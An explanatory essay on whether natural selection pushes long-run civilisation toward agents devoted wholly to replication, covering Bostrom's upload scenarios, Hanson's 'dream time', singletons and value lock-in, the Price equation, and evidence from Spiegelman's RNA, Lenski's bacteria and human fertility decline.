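# Natural selection, maximal replication and the lock-in of values in the long-term future

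## What is the argument that selection leads to maximal replication?

Natural selection is the process by which some kinds of thing become more common than others because they leave more copies. Biologists study it in living organisms, but a small literature in philosophy and futures studies applies it to the very long-term future of civilisation. The central claim of this literature is that where agents compete freely, those that devote everything they have to replicating will end up with nearly all the resources. Whatever people now care about, from friendship to (perhaps) consciousness, would then gradually disappear without anyone deciding to get rid of it. Two further questions are whether some institution could stop the process, and whether stopping it would fix one set of values in place more or less permanently.

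Selection needs three conditions. The members of a population must differ from one another (variation), offspring must tend to resemble their parents (inheritance), and some of the differences must affect how many offspring a member leaves (differential reproduction). For example, when a patient starts a course of antibiotics, a few of the bacteria carry a gene that lets them survive the drug. Their descendants carry it too, and before long most of the bacteria are resistant, even though none of them aimed at this.

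The three ingredients don't require genes, or even life. A chain letter that threatens bad luck to anyone who breaks the chain will probably outnumber one that makes no threat, and a bookkeeping method can spread from firm to firm because the firms that use it grow. A *replicator* is anything whose copies largely keep its traits, whether a gene, an organism, a program or a practice. The *fitness* of a type of replicator is the expected rate at which it leaves copies in a given environment, compared with rival types. Fitness doesn't measure merit. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, the paper that set out the argument most fully, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004) points out that a plague that killed every mammal would have proved fitter than the mammals, and nobody would call that a good result. He also counts the duplication of software minds and the spread of forms of organisation as reproduction,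 so his argument extends well beyond biology.

### The premises

*Maximal replication* means devoting all available resources to making further copies and to nothing else. The argument that selection leads there has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Agents differ in how much of their resources they spend on replication, and those that spend more leave more copies.
2. The copies inherit this difference.
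3. Resources are limited, so growing populations end up competing for them.
4. No one stops the competition or changes its rules.
5. Therefore the share of the population, and of its resources, that maximal replicators hold rises towards one.

Later sections test all four premises. Whether spending more on copies yields more copies depends on the conditions of selection and on imitation. Under the *strategy-stealing assumption*, agents with any values can copy their rivals' best strategies for gaining resources, so a lover of art could behave like a replicator for as long as necessary. Human fertility and digital minds bear on inheritance, the settlement of space bears on the limits to resources, and multicellular bodies and governments are possible examples of something that stops the competition.

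The step from the premises to the conclusion is only arithmetic. Suppose there are two types, and in each generation a maximal replicator leaves 1 + *s* copies for every one that an ordinary agent leaves. If *p*₀ is the share of maximal replicators at the start and *pₙ* their share after *n* generations, then

*pₙ* / (1 − *pₙ*) = (1 + *s*)ⁿ × *p*₀ / (1 − *p*₀).

For any *s* above zero, the right-hand side grows without limit, so *pₙ* approaches one. If maximal replicators begin as 1% of the population and have a 10% advantage, they pass one half in generation 49 and 99% in generation 97. With a 1% advantage, they reach the same levels later, in generations 462 and 924. For humans with a generation of 25 years, 924 generations take about 23,000 years. For software that copies itself once a day, they take about two and a half years.

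The model requires fairly reliable inheritance. If a tenth of the maximal replicators' copies turned into ordinary agents in each generation, a 10% advantage would no longer be enough to increase their share, because 1.1 × 0.9 is less than one. The formula does not include a limit on resources, so the share of the faster type rises even if there is plenty for everyone. The limit determines whether the slower type only becomes a smaller part of a growing whole or runs out of resources to live on.

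The premise about limited resources goes back to Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that population grows exponentially while food supply grows only linearly, so population must outgrow the food supply until misery limits it. A *Malthusian condition* is a state in which population has grown until the average income is just enough for subsistence and replacement. ACOUP's *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)* (2025), a historian's account, accepts that the conclusion follows from the premises given unlimited time, but denies that the premises were generally correct at any point in history. New techniques, trade and capital kept making room for more people, and plagues and invasions kept interrupting growth, so populations rarely reached this condition within the centuries over which states rise and fall.

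This seems right as a correction to people who use Malthus to explain the Roman economy. It is a weaker objection to an argument about the far future, which only requires that population outgrow resources eventually. Bostrom notes that even a civilisation expanding in all directions at the speed of light would gain resources only polynomially, so an exponentially growing population must eventually outgrow them. He attributes the prosperity of the last two centuries to slow human reproduction and to people wanting fewer children than they could support, either of which might change.

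### Bostrom's two scenarios

Bostrom doubts that evolution's record so far, which includes minds, language and rising living standards, is good reason to believe that it will keep producing things worth having. He calls that belief the Panglossian view. Past progress may have been luck, and our being here to observe it is only weak evidence that it wasn't. Even if life died out early on 99.9% of the planets where it arose, observers would find themselves only on the remaining planets, looking back at a long run of success. And even if the rise of intelligence was close to inevitable, we could not infer from that what comes after it. He illustrates this with two futures in which there is no catastrophe and complexity keeps increasing, but everything of value disappears.

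Both start from *uploads*, or *whole brain emulations*, which are hypothetical working software copies of particular human brains. Technicians would freeze a brain, slice it, scan the slices, reconstruct the network of neurons from the images, and run the result on a large enough computer.

In the first scenario, the Mindless Outsourcers, some people upload and make many copies of themselves. Researchers then learn to isolate single mental faculties as modules and to connect modules from different minds. Modules that follow a common standard cooperate more easily and earn more, so there is pressure to standardise. An upload that needs to do its accounts rents an arithmetic module instead of knowing arithmetic. Later it rents a language module to put its thoughts into words, and then an executive module to inspect its goals and run its affairs. Some uploads insist on doing their own thinking,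 as a hobbyist might knit their own cardigans, but they are less efficient than their rivals, who crowd them out over time. The resulting society is rich and intricate, and some of its parts are far cleverer than any human, but it may contain no one whose welfare matters.

Bostrom worries that the inhabitants might be machines without experience. He does not mind their being machines, since he sees no moral difference between neurons and silicon as such. The scenario depends on two guesses. The first is that splitting minds into separate modules would be profitable. It might not be if, for example, a mathematics module has to fit its language module so closely that the efficient package is roughly the size of a human mind. Bostrom allows for this but finds no compelling reason to be confident of it, because the human mind may be the best design only for something built out of neurons. The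 second guess is that the resulting complexes would not be conscious. He supports this mostly by analogy, noting that people do not generally suppose that a corporation has feelings over and above those of its staff, or that a surgeon who removes a piece of brain has harmed a second person. These analogies show what most of us assume but do not provide a theory of which systems are conscious, and the scenario would look quite different if large colonies of modules had experiences of their own.

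The second scenario, All-Work-And-No-Fun, does not depend on the guess about consciousness. The workers are conscious, but they no longer do anything for its own sake. Humour, love, games, dancing, philosophy and parenting matter to us because dispositions towards them helped our ancestors reproduce, and Bostrom asks why we should expect those dispositions to keep helping. He suggests that the fittest way of life in future may be ceaseless, repetitive labour that improves the eighth decimal place of some measure of output.

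One objection is that humans of the Pleistocene lived under harsh selection and still did plenty of apparently useless things. The usual evolutionary explanation is that an extravagant display, such as a peacock's tail, is a signal of quality that is hard to fake, so perhaps future agents would need music and wit to advertise their own quality. Bostrom is sceptical for three reasons. Many displays in nature serve sexual selection, and uploads copy themselves without sex. Auditors might inspect an agent directly, much as lenders now look at bank statements and ignore expensive watches. And the displays that survived might be worthless ones, like the Kwakiutl potlatch, at which rival chiefs publicly destroyed much of their wealth. These reasons seem fair, but they show only that signalling might fail to preserve play. Nobody knows how easily such agents could verify one another's qualities.

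Bostrom calls the losers in both stories *eudaemonic agents*, meaning agents that keep consciousness and activities worth having for their own sake. He distinguishes two ways rivals could outcompete them. They might gradually lose their resources and die out, which is what usually happens when one organism outcompetes another. Or they might live on indefinitely, perhaps without declining in number, while their share of the population and its wealth shrinks towards nothing. He thinks the second outcome would be a disaster too, because the maximal replicators would use up space, sunlight and matter that could have served better purposes.

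Those two outcomes are quite different, though the same word is used for both. Suppose eudaemonic agents start with half of everything and grow by 1% a year while their rivals grow by 2%. After a thousand years their share is about one part in 19,000, yet there are some 21,000 times as many of them as before. No real population could keep this up for long. Whether the result is a catastrophe depends on whether one compares it with the present or with what might have been. Bostrom says later in the paper that we should protect the total quantity of resources that eudaemonic agents hold, and that other kinds of agent could be welcome if they made that total larger. So on his account, a falling share is bad only when it reduces the amount that eudaemonic agents hold.

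He predicts neither scenario. He sees no strong reason for or against thinking that future conditions of fitness will make such outcomes the default, and he aims to replace confidence with agnosticism. The rest of the paper argues that if the default is this bad, only a coordinated change in what counts as fit, across the whole civilisation, could avert it. He already accepts that nobody has shown the scenarios to be likely, so readers who disagree with him would need a reason to think them very unlikely.

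### The spread of farming

The usual historical example is agriculture, which Guive Assadi discusses in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*. Farming produces more food from a given area than hunting and gathering, so farming societies could support more people. When growing populations fought over land, the farmers tended to win. Hunter-gatherers had to move away, die, or take up farming, and after thousands of years nearly everyone was a farmer. Yet on Assadi's account, early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than foragers. The geographer Jared Diamond called the transition the worst mistake in human history. Assadi replies that it was not really a mistake, since no one chose it. Stone Age people had no way to make a decision for the whole species.

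The evidence for some parts of this account is stronger than for others. ACOUP also describes farmers spreading over the earth and displacing, often violently, societies that lived at lower densities. The process was slow: farming reached Britain only about 6,500 years ago, and large parts of the American Great Plains and the Eurasian steppe were still grazing land 150 years ago. In a footnote, Assadi calls the role of competition at least a plausible interpretation of the genetic evidence he cites, which is more guarded than his main text. His evidence that early farmers had poor health comes from older work by Larsen (1995) and Lambert (2009), and farmers' health may well have varied by region. The health claim matters a great deal because, wherever early farmers ate as well as their neighbours, the spread of farming was just the spread of a better technique and not an example of anything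 sinister.

If the health claim holds, the example shows that a practice can take over the world while making most of those who adopt it worse off. It also shows that selection can act on a practice without replacing the people. A band of foragers that took up farming under pressure left descendants, but its way of life died out. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist now at Google DeepMind, described the same pressure on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. He said that once one group gains an advantage, the others must eventually adopt its methods or lose their resources to it.

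Farming does not illustrate *maximal* replication, because after several thousand years of selection, farming societies still spent some of their surplus on things other than children. Farmers went on building temples and holding feasts. ACOUP adds that two agrarian societies with the same food per head could differ a great deal in comfort, one with tiled roofs, good pottery and water from an aqueduct, the other with mud huts and a well. The example alone does not show whether selection had yet to reach maximal replication or was never leading to it.

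The people of the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean are an exception. They kept to foraging, and some still do. Assadi suggests that for a long time no farmers could reach them by sea. He treats this as a case of *defensive advantage*, a state of technology in which holding resources is much easier than seizing them. Groups with this advantage can ignore fitter rivals, at least until the rivals' technology improves.

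### How the idea developed

The modern form of the argument comes from the economist Robin Hanson. In 1994 he published "What If Uploads Come First", an article on the economics of uploading, and in 1998 he circulated "Burning the Cosmic Commons", a model of a race to colonise space. Bostrom drew on both. He was circulating a draft of his own paper by May 2001, and in 2002 he published a classification of existential risks, meaning risks of extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of potential. It separated sudden "bangs" from gradual "whimpers", which include the evolutionary scenarios.

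The psychiatrist Scott Alexander brought the idea to a much wider public in his blog post *Meditations on Moloch* (2014). He imagines rats on an island with plenty of food, where they live at ease and make art. Their numbers grow until food runs short. One sect then gives up art to spend more time scrounging, slightly fewer of its members die in each generation, and eventually no rat makes art. Alexander generalises this to any competition in which a competitor can gain by sacrificing some other value, with examples including sweatshops and arms races. In many of his examples, however, people are responding to incentives rather than inheriting their behaviour, so they could stop at once if they all agreed to. Selection is harder to undo, because the agents who would have wanted to stop are no longer there.

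Dafoe named the danger *value erosion* in *AI Governance* (2020). He starts from the familiar worry that developers racing to build advanced AI will cut corners on safety, and observes that the same logic applies to any human value that trades off against competitive performance. He offers privacy, relative equality and markets free of monopoly as possible present-day cases. The term has come to mean the permanent loss of much of the future's value through competitive pressure.

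*Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* (2023) added a more neutral term, *evolutionary future*, which Assadi uses for a future that competition pushes in a direction almost no one would have chosen. Such a future might still be good, because fitness and goodness are different properties that could be correlated to any degree. It counts as value erosion only if it also falls drastically short of what was possible. The distinction is useful because someone can accept that competition will shape the future and still doubt that the result would be terrible.

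### Singletons and lock-in

The premise that no one stops the competition would be false in a world with what Bostrom calls a *singleton*. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent threats to its own supremacy and to control the main features of its domain. A singleton could be a world dictator, a democratic world republic, a sufficiently powerful machine, or even a moral code that everyone follows and enforces on everyone else. It may contain great variety, as a liberal state does. A world government would not be a singleton if independent space colonies were within reach. All singletons can solve global coordination problems, and a singleton could use that ability to alter which kinds of agent thrive.

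*Lock-in* is a state in which some feature of the world, here the values that govern it, is very likely to persist for a very long time. A singleton could lead to lock-in, since Bostrom thinks that surveillance and other security technologies might make one perpetually stable, whether it was good or bad. Unchecked competition could too. According to Assadi, if technology eventually stops changing, the practices that are fittest at that point may stay dominant indefinitely, because no later revolution would displace them the way industry displaced the agrarian order. Competition may also change what agents want, so that even if they later gain the power to choose their future, they will choose with values that selection has already altered.

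MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Beyond existential risk*, argue that values, institutions and distributions of power can become locked in across a range of outcomes, not only in a wonderful future or a worthless one. They also argue that influencing which of these become locked in is a way to affect the long-term future that is separate from reducing existential risk.

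## Under what conditions does selection favour maximal replication?

In the previous section's arithmetic, maximal replicators had a constant advantage and, apart from one variation, passed it on perfectly. Real populations often depart from both assumptions. Some departures only slow their spread, while others reverse it or change which type wins.

### How a small advantage compounds

When growth is continuous, the formula in the previous section takes a simpler form. If *d* is the difference between two types' constant growth rates and *R*(*t*) is the ratio of their numbers at time *t*, then

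*R*(*t*) = *R*(0) × e^(*d* × *t*).

The formula depends only on the difference between the two types' growth rates, so a type that grows at 2.1% a year gains on one that grows at 2.0% exactly as fast as a type that shrinks at 0.9% gains on one that shrinks at 1.0%.

A type that starts at 1% of the population and grows 0.1 percentage points a year faster than the rest would reach half the population in about 4,600 years. The initial ratio is 1 to 99, so the type reaches half when e^(0.001 × *t*) = 99, which gives *t* = ln 99 / 0.001. Over an eighty-year life, its share would rise from 1% to about 1.08%, which hardly anyone would notice. The calculation makes the demanding assumption that the difference in growth rates stays the same for 4,600 years. If the advantage changes sign from one century to the next, only its long-run average matters.

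Microbiologists measure fitness in much the same way. Fink and Manhart (2026), in *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments*, recommend tracking the logarithm of this ratio, because it follows a straight line when the advantage is constant. They also show that fitness per generation and fitness per growth cycle can rank the same types differently. A simpler version of this problem arises when agents reproduce at different ages. If each parent leaves three offspring at age 30, its type grows at ln 3 / 30, or 3.7% a year. If each parent instead leaves two at age 15, the rate is ln 2 / 15, or 4.6%, so the type with smaller families grows faster.

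### What the Price equation adds

The ratio formula assumes that copies always belong to the same type as their parent. An equation that the population geneticist George Price published in 1970 drops this assumption. *The general version of Hamilton's rule* (2025) gives it in this form:

*w̄* Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w* Δ*z*)

Here *z* is an individual's value for a trait, for example 1 if it has the trait and 0 if it doesn't, and *w* is that individual's fitness. A bar marks a population average, so Δ*z̄* is the change in the average trait value from one generation to the next.

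The covariance, Cov(*w*, *z*), is the selection term. It is positive when individuals with more of the trait leave more offspring. The expectation, E(*w* Δ*z*), is the transmission term, where Δ*z* is the average trait of a parent's offspring minus the parent's own trait. This term gives more weight to parents with more offspring, and it is negative when offspring tend to have less of the trait than their parents.

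Suppose half of a population has a trait that gives it a fitness of 1.1, while the other half has a fitness of 1.0. Average fitness is 1.05. The covariance between the trait and fitness is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.025, so selection alone raises the trait's share by 0.025 / 1.05 = 0.0238 a generation. Now suppose that 5% of the bearers' offspring lose the trait. The transmission term is 0.5 × 1.1 × (−0.05) = −0.0275, which lowers the share by 0.0275 / 1.05 = 0.0262. The trait therefore declines, even though its bearers leave 10% more offspring.

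The trait's share stops declining at 45%. As the trait gets rarer, average fitness falls, so the relative advantage of agents who have it grows until it offsets the rate at which the trait is lost. Only a loss rate above about 9% would eliminate the trait. So how faithfully agents pass on their values matters as much as how far those values help them to multiply.

Imperfect transmission can help or harm the things people care about. Some copies of a maximal replicator might take up music, but some children of art lovers will find art boring. A trait can also spread to people whose parents lacked it. Some celibate religious orders, for example, have lasted for centuries by recruiting outsiders. The Price equation covers such cases because it does not depend on genes, and *Studying Language Change Using Price Equation and Pólya-urn Dynamics* applies it to language. However, the equation only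 divides change into selection and transmission. *Price's equation made clear* (2020) emphasises that neither has priority in advance, so we have to measure both before we can use the equation to make a forecast.

### Spiegelman's RNA

Mills, Peterson and Spiegelman (1967) came close to creating the conditions under which selection should produce a maximal replicator. In *An Extracellular Darwinian Experiment with a Self-Duplicating Nucleic Acid Molecule*, they asked what would happen to RNA molecules if the only demand on them was to multiply as fast as possible.

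They took the RNA of Qβ, a virus that infects bacteria. In nature this RNA has to carry the instructions for the virus's protein coat and for part of the enzyme that copies it. In the test tube, the researchers supplied the enzyme and the raw materials, so the molecules no longer needed most of those instructions. After 20 minutes they moved a small sample into a fresh tube, and they repeated this for a total of 74 transfers. They gradually cut the interval to 15 minutes, then 10, 7 and finally 5, so that molecules that copied slowly were less and less likely to finish in time.

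RNA that could infect bacteria disappeared after the fourth transfer. By the 74th, the molecules had lost 83% of the original genome. The short version produced RNA 2.6 times as fast as the original, and since each copy was 17% as long, it made new copies about 15 times as fast.

Kaj Sotala extends this result to people in *Technology will destroy human nature*, an essay from 2012. He argues that human nature depends on constraints in our environment, bodies and minds, and that technology is removing them one at a time. People who then discard whatever the old constraints made useful will outcompete those who don't, just as the short RNA displaced the long. (His figures, from 4,500 bases down to 220, imply a loss of about 95%, which is more than Mills and his colleagues reported.)

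The experiment supports part of this. Selection can quickly remove a function that no longer contributes to replication and is a burden to keep, even if the original organism needed it. But a test tube is an odd model for unrestricted competition. As *Towards open-ended evolution in self-replicating molecular systems* points out, an enzyme supplied from outside copied the RNA, so the RNA was not replicating itself. The short molecule could not have made a virus particle or infected a cell. It was fitter only in an environment that the researchers maintained, and they had set the timing to reward speed.

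Even there, the molecules still needed the sequence by which the enzyme recognises them. According to *Constructive Approaches for Understanding the Origin of Self-Replication and Evolution*, they kept it but lost all three of their genes. When Spiegelman's group repeated the procedure with a little ethidium bromide, a chemical that hinders RNA copying, the molecules acquired three small mutations and became more resistant to it. Selection in the harsher environment therefore favoured a trait other than shortness. Whether Sotala's analogy holds depends on whether a technological civilisation would be more like the tube with everything supplied or the tube with ethidium bromide.

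### Lenski's bacteria

Bacteria have to do more for themselves than Spiegelman's RNA did. In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski started 12 populations of *E. coli*, a common gut bacterium, from a single ancestral strain. Each day, researchers move 1% of each population into fresh medium containing a limited amount of glucose. The bacteria multiply about a hundredfold, or six to seven doublings, and then stop growing until the next transfer. The researchers freeze samples every 500 generations so that they can later revive them and have them compete with their ancestor.

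The experiment is still running. Michigan State University's *‘Evolution under a microscope’ going strong at MSU* (2025) describes the experiment's return from Texas after three years there. Barrick's *Return of the coli* (2025) dates the restart to 10 September 2025, at 82,000 generations. The team froze the samples for generation 82,500 that November.

The standard measure of fitness in this experiment is the number of doublings an evolved population completes for each doubling of the ancestor in the same flask. Fink and Manhart confirm an earlier fit of fitness over the first 50,000 generations to the curve (0.00515*t* + 1)^0.095, where *t* is the number of generations. The curve has no upper limit but rises more and more slowly, giving a fitness of about 1.46 at generation 10,000 and 1.70 at generation 50,000.

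In Fink and Manhart's comparison, an unbounded curve of this kind explained the data only slightly better than one that levels off (70% of the variation against 68%). Prediction provides better evidence that fitness has no ceiling. The Long-Term Evolution Experiment's *Endless Adaptations* reports that the unbounded curve predicts the course of fitness much more accurately when the researchers fit it to only the first 20,000 generations. Even without a ceiling, though, fitness would rise slowly. If the fitted curve continued to hold, the bacteria would reach twice the ancestor's rate after about 290,000 generations and three times after about 20 million.

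The slowdown seems to come from a shortage of beneficial mutations. *Changing fitness effects of mutations through long-term bacterial evolution* (Couce, Limdi and colleagues, 2024) measured how disrupting each gene in turn with an insertion affected the fitness of bacteria from different stages of the experiment. The proportion of harmful mutations changed little over 50,000 generations, while beneficial ones became scarcer. Selection can only act on variants that arise, so a population may stay far from maximal replication for a long time if beneficial ones are rare.

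The bacteria have lost some abilities they don't use. In the preprint *Frequency-dependent fitness effects are ubiquitous*, Ascensao, Abedi and colleagues (2025) studied five beneficial mutations that were common early in the experiment, two of which were deletions. One removes a group of genes for consuming ribose, a sugar that the flasks don't contain. But Grant, Maddamsetti and Lenski (2021) found that the bacteria's ability to grow without oxygen had not deteriorated, although they had lived with oxygen throughout. They suggest that whether an unused trait persists may depend on its genetic links to traits still under selection.

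In Bostrom's scenarios, a trait such as humour might last for the same reason if it relies on abilities that a working mind needs anyway. It would not have this protection if engineers could easily separate it from those abilities, as they do in the Mindless Outsourcers scenario. The evidence from bacteria doesn't show which is true of minds.

Selection didn't make the 12 populations alike either. In 2003, after about 31,000 generations, bacteria in one flask evolved the ability to feed on citrate, which had been in the medium of every flask from the start. Barrick noted in 2024 that the other 11 populations still couldn't do it. Some populations also lost accurate copying. According to the science news site IFLScience, six of the 12 had become "hypermutators" by generation 50,000 because of mutations in DNA repair genes. Selection for fast growth therefore doesn't guarantee the faithful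 inheritance that the argument depends on.

### Why winning need not mean replicating more

Michigan State University reports that several branches with different mutations often lived side by side for long periods, although Lenski and his colleagues had expected each beneficial mutation to drive its competitors extinct. *Evolution and stability of complex microbial communities driven by trade-offs* (2024) describes two strains that coexisted for thousands of generations, one forming large colonies and the other small ones.

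Part of the explanation is *frequency dependence*, meaning that a type's fitness changes with how common it is. Ascensao and colleagues mixed pairs of strains in four proportions, from about 1% to 99%, and followed each mixture for two days. In about 80% of the pairs, the advantage depended on the proportion, and it usually shrank as the fitter strain spread. Much of this happens because the glucose runs out sooner when most of the bacteria are fast growers, so their advantage has less time to build up. This effect can delay a takeover but not reverse it. In two pairs, however, the advantage changed sign at some proportion, which suggests that both strains could persist indefinitely. The compounding formula doesn't apply to such a pair, because *d* falls to zero before either strain has taken over.

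Frequency dependence can also make average fitness fall, as it does among trees in a forest. A tall tree takes light from its neighbours, so their descendants grow tall as well, until every tree is putting wood into a tall trunk that it wouldn't need if they had all stayed short.

Suppose a population of ordinary agents has a fitness of 1.2. Grabbers are always 0.1 fitter than the ordinary agents around them, but as their share rises from zero to 100%, everyone's fitness drops by 0.3. The grabbers take over, and average fitness falls from 1.2 to 1.0. By favouring the better competitor at every step, selection has taken the population from 20% growth per generation to none. Similarly, Fink and Manhart note that the biomass yield in Lenski's flasks has fallen over time. The evolved bacteria easily outcompete their ancestor but produce less biomass from the same glucose. In extreme cases such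 selection can drive a population extinct, though competition between groups may restrain it. Later sections discuss both possibilities.

The "fundamental theorem of natural selection", which the statistician and geneticist R. A. Fisher published in 1930, may seem to rule this out, but it is narrower than the common summary that selection always raises average fitness. If we use fitness itself as the trait *z* in the Price equation, the selection term becomes the covariance of fitness with itself, which is its variance and so can't be negative. Offspring inherit only part of this variation, so in the version that *The Price Equation Program* (2018) derives, the change in average fitness that selection causes in the next generation equals the *heritable* variance in fitness.

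Fisher's theorem concerns only the change in average fitness due to selection. It leaves out other effects, including competitors making the environment worse for one another. When grabbers and ordinary agents each make up half of the population, selection adds 0.0023 to average fitness in one generation, but the extra grabbing subtracts 0.0068. Average fitness therefore falls by 0.0045, which is consistent with the theorem. The theorem also doesn't imply that a population ends up at the highest possible rate of replication, because selection stops once the heritable variation has run out, whatever rate the population has reached.

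Sometimes there is no fittest type. Male side-blotched lizards in California come in three colours. Orange-throated males seize territory from blue-throated ones. Blue males guard their mates closely, which keeps out yellow-throated males. Yellow males look like females and sneak past the orange ones. When one colour is common, the colour that beats it has an advantage, so their shares can cycle without settling. Ascensao and colleagues found a milder irregularity in bacteria. For several sets of three strains, the fitness of A against C differed from the value calculated from each strain's fitness against B, by around 20% in either direction. They did not report a full cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

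Coexistence might help eudaemonic agents if their way of life gains an advantage when it becomes rare. But a cycle among three kinds of ruthless replicator would be no better than a victory for one of them. These cases refute the claim that one type's share must approach 100%, but they leave open whether any of the survivors do anything worthwhile.

### Chance, bad years and the care of offspring

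In small populations, luck can outweigh fitness. In a standard model, an individual with a 1% fitness advantage in a population of a million has about a 2% chance that its descendants eventually take over, which is some 20,000 times the chance it would have with no advantage. In a population of ten, the same advantage raises the chance only from 10% to about 11%. A 1% advantage would therefore be decisive among billions of software copies if it lasted, but it would hardly matter among ten states or ten space colonies.

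However, large populations can tolerate a lot of random loss. Izutsu and colleagues (2024) grew 48 populations of *E. coli* for 150 days and varied how much of each population they discarded at every transfer. Fitness rose more when they kept 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000 than when they kept 1 in 8. Their simulations give the same result when beneficial mutations are common, because the survivors of a severe cut have more room to multiply. Chance hinders selection more when beneficial mutations are rare.

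Varying conditions can also work against the fastest replicator. Because growth compounds, a type's long-run growth depends on the *geometric* mean of its yearly fitness, which is the *n*th root of the product over *n* years. Suppose a desert plant leaves four seeds for every seed that sprouts in a wet year and none in a dry year, and that wet and dry years alternate. A type whose seeds all sprout at once has an average fitness of 2 but dies out in the first dry year. Another type keeps half its seeds dormant, and we assume for simplicity that these all survive. Its fitness is 2.5 in a wet year and 0.5 in a dry one, an average of only 1.5. But 2.5 × 0.5 = 1.25, and the square root of 1.25 is about 1.12, so this type grows by about 12% a year on average and outcompetes the first despite its lower average fitness.

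Parents also must divide their resources among their offspring. In the 1940s the ornithologist David Lack argued that birds lay the number of eggs that produces the most surviving young, which may be well below the number they could lay. For example, if each chick in a brood of *n* has a 1 − *n*/10 chance of survival, nine eggs produce 0.9 survivors on average and five eggs produce 2.5.

Surviving longer can also substitute for copying more. *Foundations of Ecological and Evolutionary Change* (2025) includes survival in an individual's fitness, which it calculates as births minus deaths plus one. An agent that never reproduces and never dies therefore has a fitness of 1. Its share of the population shrinks while the population is growing. But once resources have run out and total numbers can't rise, the average fitness is also 1, and the agent keeps its share for as long as it can hold on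 to its resources. In a crowded world, secure property therefore matters much more than fast copying.

A defender of the argument could reply that dormant seeds, well-fed chicks and self-preservation are all ways of making more copies in the end. That seems right, so "devoting all available resources to making further copies" has to include reserves, upbringing and defence. On this reading, none of the three cases refutes the argument, since none gives an agent a reason to spend anything on art for its own sake. But we can then infer much less from the argument about what the winners would be like, because it is compatible with both Spiegelman's RNA and a creature that saves for bad years and spends decades raising a few offspring.

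### Selected to replicate and wanting to replicate

Selection can favour agents that replicate without favouring agents that *want* to replicate. Spiegelman's RNA had no wants at all, and although a reed warbler presumably has something like wants, they don't seem to include having descendants. A warbler will feed a cuckoo chick that hatches in its nest, even after the chick has pushed the warbler's own eggs over the side. The bird follows a rule, roughly "feed whatever gapes at you in the nest", which usually leads to more descendants.

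Selection acts on what agents do, regardless of their motives. Suppose one agent makes copies of itself because it values copies, and another raises the same number of offspring because it loves children. If their behaviour has the same results, neither has an advantage. So even if the agents that replicate most come to dominate the future, they wouldn't necessarily care only about replication.

The two kinds of motive lead to different behaviour when circumstances change. A rule that worked well in the conditions that shaped it can fail badly in new ones, as the warbler's does once cuckoos are around. Selection may then need many generations to replace it.

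## Why do people have fewer children than they could, and will that last?

Contraception has put humans in roughly the warbler's position. Most people want sex and many enjoy raising children, and for most of history those desires were enough to produce large families. People can now satisfy both with one or two children. As a result, the richest societies in history have some of the smallest families, even though they could feed more children than any before them. This is the most obvious counterexample to the claim that selection leads to maximal replication.

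The United Nations' 2024 projections put world fertility at about 2.2 children per woman, down from around 5 in the 1960s. A population with low child mortality needs about 2.1 to replace itself. Fertility has fallen to record lows across high-income countries, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *Is Low Fertility in High-Income Countries Here to Stay?* (2026). South Korea's rate in 2024 was 0.75.

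### Bostrom's reply

Bostrom answers that human nature is in an "evolutionary disequilibrium", meaning our evolved dispositions no longer suit the conditions in which we reproduce. A man who wanted as many offspring as possible would donate to sperm banks as often as they let him. Hardly any men do, because few people want descendants in the abstract. Couples in rich countries also have far fewer children than they could support, even though welfare programmes would keep any additional children alive.

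Bostrom thinks that if technology and society froze in their present state, selection would probably close the gap between how many children people have and how many they could have. People might evolve a direct desire for descendants, or a strong aversion to birth control. Culture might close the gap sooner, through beliefs that favour large families and condemn contraception.

Parents who have fewer children also seem to end up with fewer descendants in later generations. The opposite was plausible, because Lack's birds raise more surviving young by laying fewer eggs, and parents who concentrate their money on two children might similarly have more great-grandchildren. But *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness* (Goodman, Koupil and Lawson, 2012) found that small families in a Swedish cohort made descendants better off but left fewer of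 them. *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* (Colleran, 2016) reviews the wider literature and finds no evidence that low-fertility families turn their advantage into extra descendants later. So Bostrom seems right that present behaviour doesn't maximise offspring. Whether it is temporary is harder to say, because technology and society are still changing.

Hanson argues in *This is the Dream Time* that low fertility can't last. Wealth per person has risen only because income has grown faster than population. Even if income doubled only once a century, it would grow by a factor of about 10³⁰⁰⁰ in a million years, but the galaxy has only some 10⁷⁰ atoms. A few groups, such as Hutterites and Mormons, already have far more children than their neighbours. Hanson expects that, unless strong central controls prevent it, groups like these will outgrow the economy until most of our descendants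 live in a Malthusian condition, near subsistence. He adds that they will be "basically happy", a much more cheerful forecast than Bostrom's.

Hanson calls our era a "dream time" because wealth protects people from the consequences of false beliefs and of values that don't help them reproduce. He thinks our distant ancestors had plenty of illusions but that these rarely did them much harm, and he expects our descendants to be similarly well adapted. He sees our era as a short exception, and small families are one of his main examples of the maladaptive behavior it allows.

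His arithmetic rules out permanent growth but allows the dream time to last quite a while. Even if each atom in the galaxy could support an economy the size of today's, an economy that doubled once a century would use them all up in about 23,000 years, which is much longer than recorded history but far short of a million years. Population growth is the faster route to subsistence, and it depends on whether children inherit high fertility.

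### The breeder's equation

Animal breeders have a simple formula for how quickly a trait responds to selection:

change in the average per generation = *h*² × *S*.

Here *S*, the *selection differential*, is the average of the trait among parents, counting each parent once for every child, minus the average in the whole population. The *heritability*, *h*², is the proportion of the trait's variation that comes from genetic differences. The formula is the Price equation with the assumption that children keep a fraction *h*² of their parents' difference from the average.

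If four women have 0, 2, 2 and 4 children, the average is 2 and the variance is also 2. Of the eight children, four come from a family with four children and four from a family with two, so the average child comes from a family with three. The selection differential, *S*, is therefore 3 − 2 = 1. When the trait is family size itself, *S* always equals the variance divided by the mean. With a heritability of 0.1, the next generation would have 2.1 children on average, other things equal.

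Over about sixty years, or two generations, cultural and economic change lowered the world's average number of children by almost three, while selection at this rate would have raised it by 0.2.

The heritability of fertility also varies. It seems to be close to zero where people have little control over family size, as expected, since selection tends to remove heritable differences in traits so closely tied to fitness. When conditions change, differences that used to have no effect on fertility can start to affect it. For example, a mild lack of interest in babies would hardly have affected family size before reliable contraception.

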